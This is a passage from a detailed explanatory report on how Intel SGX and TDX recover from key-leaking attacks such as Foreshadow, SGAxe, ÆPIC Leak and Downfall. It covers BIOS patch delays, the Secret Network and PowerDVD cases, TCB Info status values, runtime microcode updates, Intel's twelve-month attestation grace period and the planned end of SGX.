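
There is a strong case that the recovery worked for the keys, and nobody had to replace a processor. The researchers had taken derived keys from enclave memory, and none of their accounts describes reading the root secrets in the fuses, so the new keys did not depend on anything known to have leaked. On the *Foreshadow* site, the researchers said they were still evaluating the patches and had found no vulnerabilities in them. In their conference slides, they also presented Intel's microcode and TCB recovery as the remedy and advised disabling hyper-threading. The researchers and Intel largely agreed on these points.

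Intel stressed that fixes were available on the day of disclosure, while Van Bulck and colleagues stressed how far the damage had spread from one flaw. A leak from memory exposed a sealing key, which exposed the attestation key, and that undermined every remote party's reason to trust SGX. They called the design brittle and, in their slides, urged designers of similar systems to avoid a single point of failure. Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* drew a harsher lesson, since even perfectly written software had been vulnerable.

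Re-keying could not fix the weakness behind this criticism. After the update, an attacker who obtained a new sealing key could still use it to forge quotes. Another leak from enclave memory would expose the new keys, as the SGAxe attack did in 2020.

The update also could not undo earlier thefts. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, recommended that users consider re-keying their SGX applications as well as the trusted computing base, in case an attacker had already taken keys. A BIOS update could re-key the platform, but to re-key each application, users needed an update from its support team.

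## Keys extracted again and updates that came late, 2019–2023

The keys that Intel issued after Foreshadow stayed secret only until researchers found another way to read an enclave's memory. They found several between 2019 and 2023, and Intel responded with further TCB recoveries. Each time, computer makers had to release a new BIOS, owners had to install it, and relying parties had to require the new version. These steps could take most of a year.

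### Five attacks after Foreshadow

| Attack | Made public | What leaked | Kind of fix | Fix or TCB recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | 2019 | AES keys in use inside an enclave | Microcode that restricts software control of the voltage | Microcode in the fourth quarter of 2019 |
| Load Value Injection (LVI) | March 2020 | Memory and keys of enclaves with vulnerable code | Barriers in the enclave's own code | Intel announced a recovery with the fix |
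| SGAxe | June 2020 | Enclave memory, sealing keys and the attestation key | Microcode | Microcode due on 9 June 2020, recovery to follow |
| ÆPIC Leak | 9 August 2022 | Part of an enclave's memory, including sealing and attestation keys | Microcode | 29 November 2022 for some platforms, January 2023 for popular servers and desktops |
| Downfall | 8 August 2023 | Data in registers that AES instructions use, including keys | Microcode | New version data on the day of disclosure, general enforcement later in 2023 |

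For Plundervolt, LVI and SGAxe, the last column has no recovery date, because Intel put no attestation dates in its advisories before 2021.

Plundervolt used a software interface for the processor's voltage and frequency to cause errors in SGX computations, as defuse.ca explains. A faulty AES calculation can reveal its key. Intel returns "configuration needed" for a patched machine that leaves the voltage control unlocked, so relying parties can see this setting, as they can with hyper-threading.

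LVI let an attacker make an enclave's own code compute briefly with a false value and leak the enclave's data. Developers had to rebuild their enclaves with barrier instructions that stop the processor from executing ahead. A relying party that knows which build has these barriers can recognise it by its fingerprint.

*SoK*, the SGX.Fail paper by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists the microcode that each generation of chips needed. A Kaby Lake processor, from 2016, needed fixes for nine attacks between 2018 and 2023, and the fixes arrived in seven quarters. If each of those quarters had used one step in the chain of keys, a 32-step chain would have lasted more than twenty years at that rate. Intel's support ended sooner. The study lists Skylake, from 2015, as past its end of life when Downfall appeared, so its owners had no new version to install.

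### SGAxe: a key from a fully updated machine

In *SGAxe*, Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin extracted an attestation key from a machine that had every published fix and that Intel's attestation service trusted. They built on an earlier attack, CacheOut. After previous leaks, Intel had changed its microcode to overwrite small buffers inside the processor core so that the next program could not read leftover data. CacheOut still worked because data could move from the L1 cache into a buffer after the overwriting. It could even read data from an enclave that was not running, so no precaution in the enclave's code would have stopped it.

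The researchers installed the fixes for Foreshadow, Plundervolt and several other leaks, and used Intel's newest enclaves, which included the barriers against LVI. They also fitted a separate graphics card, because Intel's integrated graphics had its own leak. They then attacked Intel's genuine quoting enclave. Intel's code erases the sealing key immediately after using it, but they still recovered the key and used it to decrypt the chip's attestation key.

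They then wrote an imitation of the quoting enclave that signs any report without checking it. In one forged quote, they replaced the enclave's fingerprint with the words "This enclave should not be trusted" and filled the space for a connection key with a nursery rhyme. Intel's service returned "OK" and signed its answer. They also ran the imitation on a second computer, which had failed attestation because of the graphics leak but now passed because its quotes appeared to come from the first machine.

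A relying party that followed Intel's strictest policy would have accepted these quotes. The stolen key belonged to the newest version, so Intel could not mark that version as out of date. The machine could still leak the new keys it had received in earlier recoveries.

Version 4 of the interface to Intel's service returned the warning "software hardening needed" for machines vulnerable to LVI. Nearly all machines were vulnerable at the time, so the warning gave a relying party little help in spotting a forger. Version 3 omitted the warning and returned "OK". According to the SGAxe paper, the messaging app Signal already treated the version 4 warning as "OK".

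Van Schaik and colleagues also considered how a stolen attestation key would affect two applications. Signal planned to compare users' address books with its list of members inside an enclave, so that Signal could not read them. With the key, a dishonest server operator could falsely prove to users' phones that this enclave was running and collect their contacts. Town Crier used enclaves to deliver data from websites to programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its use of several enclaves was meant to limit the damage if one was compromised. But with unlinkable signatures, which Intel did not recommend by default, an attacker with one stolen key could pose as all of the enclaves and win any vote among them.

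The researchers told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019 and published their first results on 27 January 2020. They write that Intel published no countermeasures then but promised microcode for 9 June. The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel had already sent a fix to computer makers in January. Both accounts may be right, because makers can receive microcode before its public release, and the later SGX.Fail survey found that Lenovo had patched some products months before other makers. But most owners waited more than four months for a fix after the leak became public.

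Intel replied that SGAxe relied on the CacheOut flaw, which its microcode now mitigated. The Hacker News reported that Intel would also carry out a TCB recovery to invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed. As with Foreshadow, the researchers do not describe gaining access to the fuses, so issuing new keys was a reasonable remedy, but it could not help relying parties that had already trusted a forged quote.

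### How long a new BIOS took

Once Intel had a fix, owners depended on their computer's maker for a BIOS update, because a machine with EPID attestation needed a new BIOS to show a higher security version number. Computer makers are careful with BIOS updates because a faulty one can disable the motherboard, and they have to test each product separately.

SGX.Fail measured how long this took. The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte. Because the makers' descriptions were inconsistent, they wrote software to search the files for microcode, and it found about 173,000 updates. In about 5,300 cases, an update was the first to fix one of six known SGX vulnerabilities on a particular product.

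| What the researchers measured | Fastest maker's median | Overall median | Slowest maker's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX fix, counted from public disclosure | 25 days (HP) | 52 days | 125 days (Lenovo) |
| Any Intel microcode, counted from its first appearance in any BIOS | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 61 days | 329 days (Lenovo) |
| Any AMD microcode, counted the same way | Just over 70 days (MSI) | 98 days | 1,043 days (Lenovo) |

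The 52 days in the first row is the median maker's figure. The researchers suspect that much of Lenovo's very long time for AMD microcode results from their method.

In *SGX.Fail*, a 2023 talk on the study, Genkin and Garman said that BIOS releases came 37 to 329 days after public disclosure. The paper uses the same two numbers for all Intel microcode, whether or not it fixed a security flaw, and counts from when the microcode first appeared in any maker's BIOS. The range of 25 to 125 days is therefore the better estimate for SGX fixes.

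Even this range is probably too favourable. Makers sometimes removed old updates, and the researchers had to trust the upload dates on the makers' sites. They also counted only products that eventually received a fix, and did not estimate how many never received one.

Somebody also has to install the BIOS from the maker's website, usually by hand. The researchers could not check remotely which BIOS people were running, but they suspect that many machines never received the update. Owners who install it may also have to reset SGX manually in the BIOS settings. Intel gives this remedy, along with installing the maker's latest BIOS, in *Encountered Error*, a support article for machines that still count as out of date after a recovery.

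Microsoft delivered three of the same six fixes through Windows within a week of disclosure, and its slowest fix took 83 days. Machines updated this way would still have failed attestation without a new BIOS.

### The Secret Network

Researchers reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel on 5 December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to mark unpatched machines that used EPID attestation as out of date no later than 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. In the meantime, Intel's service still reported them as trusted, although the attack code was public.

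The Secret Network relied on that answer. Anyone can read every transaction on most blockchains, but Secret encrypts transactions and processes them inside SGX enclaves on its operators' machines. It launched this feature in September 2020. In early October 2022, the network's market value was about $150 million. Every enclave held a copy of the same 32-byte secret, called the consensus seed, which had not changed since the launch. Keys derived from the seed could decrypt every private transaction and account balance.

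To join, a new machine published an attestation. If the existing machines accepted it, they sent the new machine the encrypted seed. The new machine's enclave then sealed the seed on disk, so the machine did not have to attest again after a restart or an upgrade. Operators needed a deposit of about $35,000 to propose new blocks of transactions. But they could run a machine without that role, and Genkin and Garman put the cost of joining that way at less than a dollar.

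Members of the network believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them because Secret's documentation required a server feature that none of the machines in the published attack supported. The researchers found a server processor with the same flaw, and later learned that Secret had also been admitting machines without the required feature. They bought a server with an Intel Xeon E-2334 processor and registered it. Intel's service accepted it as trusted, and they extracted the consensus seed.

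They decrypted only their own transactions and a private digital artwork they had made for the test. To prove that they had held the seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it, then disposed of the network's private keys. They could not use the seed to steal or create money, but they could have reconstructed every user's balance and transfer history, which would have turned Secret into an ordinary transparent blockchain.

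On 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem, Secret's developers stopped all new registrations by revoking their own credential with Intel's attestation service. On 2 November they began to readmit processor types without the flaw. Intel doesn't publish which EPID groups correspond to which processors and microcode, so Secret needed Intel's help to work out which groups to block. Secret later moved the whole network to a new seed, and its operators erased the old one.

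Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms, but popular SGX servers and desktops did not get it until January 2023. Van Schaik and colleagues write that Intel moved the date only after their disclosure. Even the earlier date was 112 days after publication and almost a year after the first report.

It was too late to secure the old seed. According to the website for *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, an attacker only had to register a vulnerable machine before the freeze. The attacker could then attack the sealed copy of the seed on that machine's disk at any time, without contacting the network again. A later TCB recovery would not prevent this, because the attacker could keep the old microcode.

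Secret's developers estimated that about 4 per cent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The owners of those nodes may not have intended to attack anyone. But SGX.Fail points out that an attacker could have prepared a machine without leaving a record on the blockchain, and the estimate does not include such machines. Nobody can establish whether someone else took the seed.

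### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the decryption keys in an enclave so that the computer's owner could not copy them. CyberLink's server sent those keys after an attestation. Unlike Secret, it also accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date.

The researchers took advantage of this with an unpatched laptop processor, a Skylake Core i7-6820HQ. They extracted its attestation key using Foreshadow, which had been public for about four years. They then ran CyberLink's enclave as an ordinary program and signed its quotes with the stolen key. CyberLink's server accepted the quotes as genuine and sent the disc keys. The researchers used these keys to play an unmodified disc in another video player, on a Linux machine without SGX.

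This also helps settle whether Intel revoked the old EPID groups after Foreshadow or only marked them as out of date. Intel had evidently not revoked this processor's group, at least, because a key stolen with Foreshadow still got the "out of date" answer years later. That answer gave CyberLink the information it needed to reject the machine, but CyberLink had chosen to accept out-of-date machines.

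CyberLink had a commercial reason not to insist on trusted machines, because doing so would have turned away customers whose computer makers had never released an update. Someone who buys a film and a disc drive does not expect to update a motherboard's BIOS before watching the film. The SGX requirement had already reduced the number of suitable computers, and Intel had removed SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors.

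The researchers disclosed the problem to CyberLink and helped it respond. They recommended giving each small group of customers a different disc key. If a copied film appeared online, the industry could then trace it to a group and stop using that group's key for new discs. They do not report that CyberLink stopped accepting outdated machines, and SGX.Fail predicted that it would continue to accept them.

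### Admitting unpatched machines or turning customers away

A vendor that insists on patched machines loses customers, including some who can't comply. In the SGX.Fail survey, the median manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to release fixes for half of the products it eventually fixed. A vendor that required the fix from the first day would have rejected machines still waiting for it, even if their owners were willing to update.

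A vendor that accepts unpatched machines keeps those customers but also admits anyone who exploits the flaw. Cybernetica warns that automated tools for attacks of this type are already in circulation, so the risk extends beyond laboratories. The right choice depends on how much harm a break would do. A copied film loses its owner some sales, and the studio can change the keys on later discs, whereas a leaked consensus seed exposed the finances of everyone who had used the network.

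Secret had chosen the strict policy, but it depended on when Intel enforced the fix. Genkin and Garman blame the single attestation service, because it treated all SGX users alike. Secret needed Intel to reject unpatched machines quickly, while vendors like CyberLink needed time for their customers to update, so one enforcement date could not suit both.

Intel also delayed enforcement for technical reasons. It had planned to enforce another set of fixes in its production service from 19 July 2022, but after reports of functional problems on some products, it postponed this, aiming to start no later than 18 April 2023. Intel said the problems did not make the fixes less effective, so owners without those problems could still protect their machines. But for another nine months, a relying party might be unable to tell these owners from those who had not applied the fixes.

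Cloud companies can add a further delay. Microsoft documentation still online in January 2025 listed a version baseline from November 2020 as the default for Azure's attestation service, though customers could choose a newer or older one. A customer who kept the default would not learn whether a machine had the later fixes for ÆPIC Leak or Downfall. Microsoft's *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM* describes a smaller lag in another Azure service, which supplied version data numbered 14 when Intel had reached 16. Microsoft said it did this to avoid attestation failures for customers who needed more time to patch. CyberLink had made much the same choice, but Microsoft's customers could override theirs.

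Vendors can also limit what an unpatched machine receives. SGX.Fail suggests using many encryption keys instead of one master key, and admitting new machines by invitation while a flaw remains unfixed. It also advises vendors to write a recovery plan in advance, and suggests that Secret could freeze registration automatically whenever someone publishes a new SGX flaw. Secret's own freeze blocked new machines but came 56 days after ÆPIC Leak was published. An automatic freeze would have inconvenienced new operators but let existing ones continue.

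### What new keys cannot restore

Re-keying works better for signatures than for encryption. Once relying parties reject the old version, a thief can do little with a stolen attestation key, but can still use a stolen decryption key to decrypt everything the owner encrypted with it.

Secret's new seed protects the transactions that users make after the change. The earlier transactions are on a public blockchain, and anyone could have copied them. Anyone with a copy and the old seed can read them, whatever Intel does to the processors or Secret does to the network. Van Schaik and colleagues therefore conclude that users should assume all private transactions from before the change are compromised.

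SGX is meant to protect data from the person who controls the machine, but that person usually stores the encrypted files and can keep copies to read later with an old sealing key. Data that is not public is safer from outsiders, who may not have the files.

An application can reduce this loss by changing its keys regularly, even when no one has discovered a theft. If Secret had changed its seed every month and erased the old one, a machine that joined in September 2022 might have exposed one month of transactions instead of two years. The network would have been more complicated to run, and a thief who stayed in it throughout could still have collected each seed. SGX.Fail also advises developers to plan how they will remove data from machines that were trusted when they received it, because an attacker can often break into an enclave later. Developers cannot, however, make a dishonest operator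 delete his copies.

### Downfall and nearly a year of secrecy

Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, published the Downfall attack on 8 August 2023. It exposed data in the processor's vector registers, which hold several values at once and which AES instructions also use. The attack could reveal enclaves' sealing keys. It affected more types of processor than ÆPIC Leak did, including many Xeon models in cloud data centres.

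Intel had known about Downfall for nearly a year before it was made public. Keeping the flaw secret gave Intel time to write and test microcode before the disclosure could alert attackers, but it also kept relying parties from preparing. During that year, a machine could have every published fix, get a clean attestation result from Intel and still be vulnerable to Downfall. It is hard to tell whether attackers discovered the flaw independently in that time.

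Part of the recovery from ÆPIC Leak happened during the same period. A Rocket Lake server like the one in the Secret experiment could receive its new microcode in January 2023, derive new keys and count as trusted again. Downfall also affected Rocket Lake, so those new keys were at risk until the server received another update in the third quarter of 2023.

Intel responded faster once Downfall was public. It published new version data the same day, and relying parties that requested the data could reject unpatched machines before the general enforcement date.

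## Runtime updates and the twelve-month grace period, 2021–2026

Relying parties could act on Downfall at once because Intel's newer attestation scheme let them choose how recent their version data had to be. In that scheme, they check quotes themselves against data that Intel signs and publishes, whereas Intel's own service checked every quote under EPID.

Intel also gave operators a way to install some fixes without restarting the server. And it extended, from about six weeks to twelve months, the time before its default data marks unpatched machines as out of date.

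### A certificate for each chip and level

Intel calls the certification key behind a quote the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). A chip gets a new PCK when its CPUSVN rises, and Intel certifies the new key for that chip at its new TCB level. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel defines a TCB level as the list of version numbers of a platform's components, which together describe its security.

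A server with several processors has to register with Intel before it can get certificates. Intel checks that the platform is genuine, stores the keys it receives and uses them to derive the certificates for later levels.

Recovery is simpler than under EPID because the chip does not have to join a new group after an update. The operator downloads the certificate for the new PCK from Intel and can cache it locally, so the server does not have to contact Intel each time a customer requests a quote.

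This scheme gives up the anonymity that EPID provided. Every quote can now be traced to a certificate for one platform, so two relying parties that compare certificates can recognise the same server. In return, Intel can revoke one stolen key without rejecting a whole group of uncompromised chips. This seems a good exchange for a hospital that rents servers, since it already knows whose machines they are, but it would have been harder to defend for a home computer that plays films.

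### Matching a server to a level

The version data comes in a signed file called TCB Info. For a given type of platform, it lists the TCB levels from newest to oldest, with a status and date for each. For any level that is not up to date, the file can also list the security advisories that explain why, according to an Intel forum post.

A relying party takes the server's version numbers from its PCK certificate and compares them with the newest level. The server reaches that level only if none of its numbers is lower than the one listed. If any number is lower, the relying party tries the next level down, and it stops at the first level that the server reaches. A made-up example with two components shows how this works:

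| Level | Microcode | Start-up module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | UpToDate |
| B | 4 | 3 | OutOfDate |
| C | 4 | 2 | OutOfDate |

Suppose an operator has loaded microcode 5 through the operating system but has not installed the new BIOS, which contains version 3 of the start-up module. The server still has version 2 of the module, so it misses levels A and B and matches level C. The relying party therefore gets OutOfDate, even though the server has the newest microcode.

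When Intel discloses the next flaw, it adds a level with microcode 6 to the top of the file and changes the status of level A to OutOfDate.

TDX adds the TDX module, Intel's software for managing protected virtual machines. The relying party reads the module's version from the quote rather than from the PCK certificate. A microcode fix with a higher SVN gives the chip a new PCK, but a new TDX module alone does not. Someone who had stolen a server's current PCK could therefore forge a quote with any module version.

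### What the status values mean

TCB Info has four basic status values:

| Status | Meaning | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every fix that the file requires, and needs no further change | Current microcode, BIOS and settings |
| OutOfDate | At least one component is older than the file requires | A missing microcode or BIOS update |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but one of its settings leaves a risk | Hyper-threading or integrated graphics on, or voltage control unlocked |
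| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but enclaves also need protection in their own code | A flaw such as LVI |

Intel combines these values when a platform has more than one problem. A server with an old version and a risky setting gets OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded. Two advisories, INTEL-SA-00615 and INTEL-SA-00657, call for changes to enclave code. According to Intel, a patched platform affected by either gets SWHardeningNeeded if hyper-threading is off and ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded if it is on.

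The owner of a platform with the status SWHardeningNeeded cannot raise it to UpToDate, because Intel cannot see which enclaves contain the required software protection. A relying party that accepts only UpToDate must reject all of these machines, so a more practical policy is to accept SWHardeningNeeded for enclave builds that the relying party knows to be protected.

### Raising the version on a running server

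Processors can load new microcode while they are running, and many fixes take effect immediately. But before 2021, attestation could not show such a fix if anyone had used an enclave since the machine last started. *Runtime Microcode Updates with Intel Software Guard Extensions* (Intel, 2021) specified an instruction called EUPDATESVN to remove this restriction. Intel wanted this because many operators promise customers that servers will almost always be available, and restarts for security updates make those promises difficult to keep.

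The processor records the microcode's security version when software first uses SGX after a restart, and attestation keeps showing that version even after a runtime microcode update. The restriction existed because an enclave that started under vulnerable microcode may already have leaked its secrets, and loading a fix does not make it safe. If the processor raised its CPUSVN while such an enclave was running, the compromised enclave could get an attestation showing the patched version. The EUPDATESVN instruction therefore works only when no enclaves are left.

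The procedure has five main steps:

1. The operator's management software loads the new microcode on every processor core.
2. The operating system prevents programs from using SGX. On a machine that hosts virtual machines, the host software can suspend or shut down those that have enclaves.
3. The operating system removes the existing enclaves and marks every page of enclave memory as unused.
4. It runs EUPDATESVN. The processor checks that enclave memory is empty, generates new internal keys and raises the CPUSVN to match the loaded microcode.
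5. The operating system allows SGX again, and programs rebuild their enclaves.

If any enclave page is still in use at step 4, the instruction fails and the old CPUSVN stays in place. It also fails if the processor cannot collect enough randomness for a new key, in which case the operating system can try again. If the loaded microcode has no higher version, the instruction reports that there was nothing to update.

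The chip generates a new random paging key to encrypt enclave memory that the operating system temporarily moves elsewhere. Its sealing keys and PCK change with the CPUSVN. An enclave can still open data it sealed before the shutdown, but it loses anything it held only in memory.

It is less clear how the runtime procedure fits the chain of keys. In Johnson and colleagues' design, code that runs at reset computes the key for the current version, erases any newer keys and locks the fuses, so microcode that arrives later cannot compute a newer key until the next restart. A chip that re-keys itself while running must get the newer key some other way, and the white paper does not explain how. Presumably the part of the processor that checks and loads microcode can still access that key. If so, a flaw in that part would be as serious as a flaw in the reset code.

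### Support in Linux

A processor needs the operating system's help to run this procedure. In 2022, an Intel developer, Cathy Zhang, proposed that Linux destroy all running enclaves and execute EUPDATESVN after every successful microcode update. Reshetova (2025), in *Enable automatic SVN updates for SGX enclaves*, rejected this as too disruptive. Most microcode updates do not change the security version, so programs would usually have lost their enclaves unnecessarily.

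Reshetova, also at Intel, proposed a gentler method in May 2025, more than three and a half years after the specification. Linux counts the programs and virtual machines using SGX. After the count falls to zero, Linux runs EUPDATESVN the next time a program asks to use SGX, before the first new enclave starts. Usually the processor has no newer version to adopt, and the program continues as normal. Linux skips this step on older processors that lack the instruction.

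This method never interrupts a running enclave, but it also cannot make an operator finish a recovery. On a shared cloud server, one customer who keeps an enclave open can delay the new version for everyone else on the machine, so the operator has to arrange a time when all enclaves are stopped. *x86/sgx* (Reshetova, 2025), the patch that adds the instruction, treats all running enclaves and internal keys as compromised whenever an SGX-related microcode update arrives. On that assumption, leaving old enclaves running for convenience is a risk.

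If the system does not support EUPDATESVN, the operator can instead restart the server and have the operating system load the microcode before the first enclave starts. Intel accepts this for flaws that are eligible for a runtime update, so the operator does not have to wait for the computer's maker to release a new BIOS.

### Fixes that still need a BIOS

Whether an operator can avoid a restart depends on which component has the flaw. Intel sorts its fixes roughly as follows:

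| What needs fixing | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Microcode that can take effect at runtime | Load it, stop all enclaves, run EUPDATESVN and start the enclaves again |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load for attestation | Install a new BIOS and restart |
| A signed start-up module | Install a new BIOS and switch the machine fully off and on |
| The TDX module | Replace it at runtime if the host software supports this, or restart and load the new one |
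| One of Intel's own enclaves | Update and reload it, with no restart |

The microcode fix for one Xeon 6 flaw, for example, needs a new BIOS. Intel (2025) disclosed the flaw on 12 August 2025 in the advisory INTEL-SA-01367. It could let an attacker gain privileges on processors that used SGX or TDX.

Intel's list of fixes for recoveries 17 to 21 covers February 2024 to February 2026. Third-generation Xeon Scalable servers needed fixes in two of these five recoveries. In autumn 2024, one fix could be installed at runtime, but two others needed a new BIOS, so operators had to restart anyway. In May 2025, a runtime update was enough. Fourth-generation Xeon servers needed a new BIOS in three of the four recoveries that affected them, and only a new TDX module in the other.

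EUPDATESVN therefore removes the restart from some recoveries, but many still depend on BIOS updates from the computer makers.

### From six weeks to twelve months

After disclosing a flaw, Intel waits before making the new version data the default. In the meantime, it publishes two or more valid TCB Info files, and a server without the new fixes can pass as up to date against an older one. In *Act now*, an article for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) reports that these files used to be at most six weeks apart. For the recovery of 12 March 2024, Intel kept the older file valid for six months after disclosure. It extended the period to twelve months for the recovery of 12 November 2024 and has kept that policy since.

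Intel justifies the delay by saying that users who have not updated could otherwise be shut out. Scott_R_Intel also says the longer period is part of an effort to give customers more choice, since they can request strict data or use the more lenient default. If attestation failed everywhere on the first day, relying parties might turn off the check altogether.

Beekman objects that the longer period leaves customers unable to tell whether their provider has patched. A relying party may get its TCB Info from the provider along with the quote. Both the old and the new file had valid Intel signatures, so a relying party that checked only the signatures could not tell that a newer file existed. A provider could therefore leave a known flaw open for a year by sending its customers the older file.

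This is a strong objection, because the party that SGX and TDX are meant to guard against also decides when to install the fix. The argument doesn't depend on Fortanix's product, although Fortanix has a commercial interest and the article promotes its product as already able to detect old files. Intel also made a change that addressed the objection. Beekman writes that Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024 and that Intel began publishing a signed list of version data numbers in April 2025.

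The BIOS delays do not justify the full twelve months. Six weeks was probably too short for many owners, since the median delay in the SGX.Fail survey was 52 days, but a year is about seven times that median. Testing and scheduling account for some of the extra time, though a provider that starts promptly should rarely need the whole period.

### Early, standard and numbered data

A relying party can request TCB Info from Intel in three ways. If it requests "early" data, it gets the newest file, which is available from the day of disclosure. If it requests "standard" data or does not specify, it gets the file whose twelve-month grace period has ended. It can also request a particular file by its TCB evaluation data number, which rises by one with each recovery.

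These are the dates for the four most recent rounds on Intel's list:

| Round | Disclosure, when "early" data became available | Date on which it becomes "standard" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21, for TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The rounds overlap because Intel starts a new one every few months. Between 10 February and 13 May 2026, the early data was from round 21 and the default data was still from round 18, so a relying party that never changed the default was three rounds behind.

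Requesting data by number helps when neither the early nor the standard data fits. Suppose that in March 2026 a cloud company has installed all the fixes through round 20 and is still working on round 21. Its TDX servers come out as OutOfDate under the early data. They pass under the standard data, but so would servers that had also missed round 20. A customer who requests number 20 can accept the company's servers and still reject any that lack the round 20 fixes.

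The signed list of numbers also answers Beekman's objection, if relying parties use it. They can compare the number in the TCB Info they receive with the latest one on the list and reject a file that is older than their policy allows, but Intel has left the lenient choice as the default. Older verification software does not make this comparison, and customers who buy verification as a service have to ask whether their supplier does.

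### Recovery 21

On 10 February 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed several flaws in the TDX module under the number INTEL-SA-01397 and rated them high severity. One flaw, a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two operations), could let an attacker gain privileges. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* linked the disclosure to a joint review of TDX by Intel and Google. Google reports that the review found several new vulnerabilities in version 1.5 of the module.

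Suppose the image service now runs in a TDX virtual machine on a fourth-generation Xeon server, and the hospital checks it on 1 March 2026. The server needs version 1.5.24 of the module but has an older one. With the early data, the hospital gets OutOfDate and can withhold its images. With the default data, it can get a clean result, even if the provider has also missed the August 2025 fixes. The default data doesn't require those fixes until 12 August 2026, or the new module until 10 February 2027.

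The usual reason for delay is also weaker for round 21, because operators did not need a new BIOS. They could replace the TDX module at runtime if their host software supported it, and otherwise had to restart the server to load the new one. They still got the same twelve months as for a fix that depends on the computer's maker.

Intel's list still ended at round 21 in June 2026. On 11 August 2026, Intel disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, which its own staff had found, in advisory INTEL-SA-01436 (Intel, 2026). They affect version 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers, and 2.0.16 and earlier on Xeon 6. Round 21 requires only 1.5.24 and 2.0.14, so a server could meet that requirement and still have all the new flaws that apply to its model.

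The August advisory does not mention a further recovery, but an earlier advisory on the TDX module, INTEL-SA-01245, announced a planned one and warned that attestation results would change. Intel may be planning round 22 without having announced it in the August advisory. Until a new round begins, a relying party that wants the August fixes has to set its own minimum module version, because even the early data from round 21 does not require them.

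### Two mistakes in Intel's data and software

The early data can also be too strict. In round 19, Intel meant to accept a runtime microcode update as the remedy for INTEL-SA-01153 on several processors, but the data it published in May 2025 mistakenly required a new BIOS for the best result. Even if an operator loaded the microcode, stopped the enclaves and ran EUPDATESVN, as Intel instructed, strict relying parties would still see the server as not fully patched.

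In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel's moderator, Scott_R_Intel, called this "over-enforcing" and announced a correction for 8 August, 87 days after the round began. The correction covered third-generation Xeon Scalable servers, a related family of Xeon D processors and some older Coffee Lake chips, with other products to follow. Operators had to download new PCK certificates, and anyone with a cache had to refresh it.

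Only relying parties that had asked for the early data, or for number 19, encountered the error. Round 19 did not become the default until May 2026, nine months after the planned correction. This is an argument for some delay, because Intel can find mistakes before they affect everyone. It does not show that the delay has to be a year, since Intel announced the correction within three months.

The other mistake was in Intel's verification library, which omitted some advisory numbers when it reported why a TDX platform was out of date. The status was correct, but a relying party might accept an old platform if a particular flaw does not affect it, and an incomplete list could lead it to the wrong decision. Intel noticed the problem in round 18, adjusted some of its published data as a workaround and released a corrected library in late 2025. In August 2026, it issued advisory INTEL-SA-01421,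 which lists versions 1.14 to 1.23 as affected and rates the flaw as medium severity (Intel, 2026).

### When Intel stops servicing a processor

Recovery also ends at some point in a processor's life. Intel stops providing updates to the broad market on each product's End of Servicing Updates date, though its notice INTEL-DOC-10000 says it may then offer extended servicing for a fee. On the later End of Servicing Lifetime date, Intel stops both issuing updates and assessing the product for vulnerabilities.

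After the second date, a platform loses its positive attestation result at the next TCB recovery. Intel states in notice INTEL-DOC-10001 that neither UpToDate nor any similar result will then be possible. The owner cannot restore the result by installing an update or changing a setting. The processor can still run enclaves and open its sealed files, but a relying party that follows Intel's data will not send it new secrets.

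This rule is reasonable, because Intel can't vouch for a processor it no longer examines, but its timing is less satisfactory. If Intel had stopped servicing a chip on 1 March 2025, relying parties with early data would have lost the positive result on 13 May 2025, when round 19 began. Those with default data could have kept it until 13 May 2026, more than fourteen months after Intel stopped looking for flaws. To avoid this gap, a relying party has to check the servicing dates itself.

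### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would end SGX after its next generation of Xeon server processors, Diamond Rapids. According to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware), Intel will concentrate on TDX and keep issuing security updates for SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids is not on sale yet. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) described test samples at a conference and gave 2027 as the launch year.

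Intel said that customers prefer to protect whole virtual machines, which is easier to deploy on a large scale. A developer has to write or change a program to use an SGX enclave, while TDX can protect existing software with few changes. The long series of attacks on SGX may have affected demand, but Intel's announcement, as Tom's Hardware reports it, did not give security as a reason for the decision.

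Recovery will continue under TDX, which uses the same PCK certificates and TCB Info. But on current servers, an SGX quoting enclave also signs the quotes for TDX virtual machines, so Intel will need another way to produce them on processors without SGX. Intel plans to improve TDX attestation but has not said when the improved version will be available.

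## AMD's versioned keys and the loss of the root secret, 2019–2026

Intel's recoveries all depended on nobody extracting the root secret from the fuses. AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, started without versioned keys and added them later. Researchers have since extracted the root secret from the first AMD processors with versioned keys.

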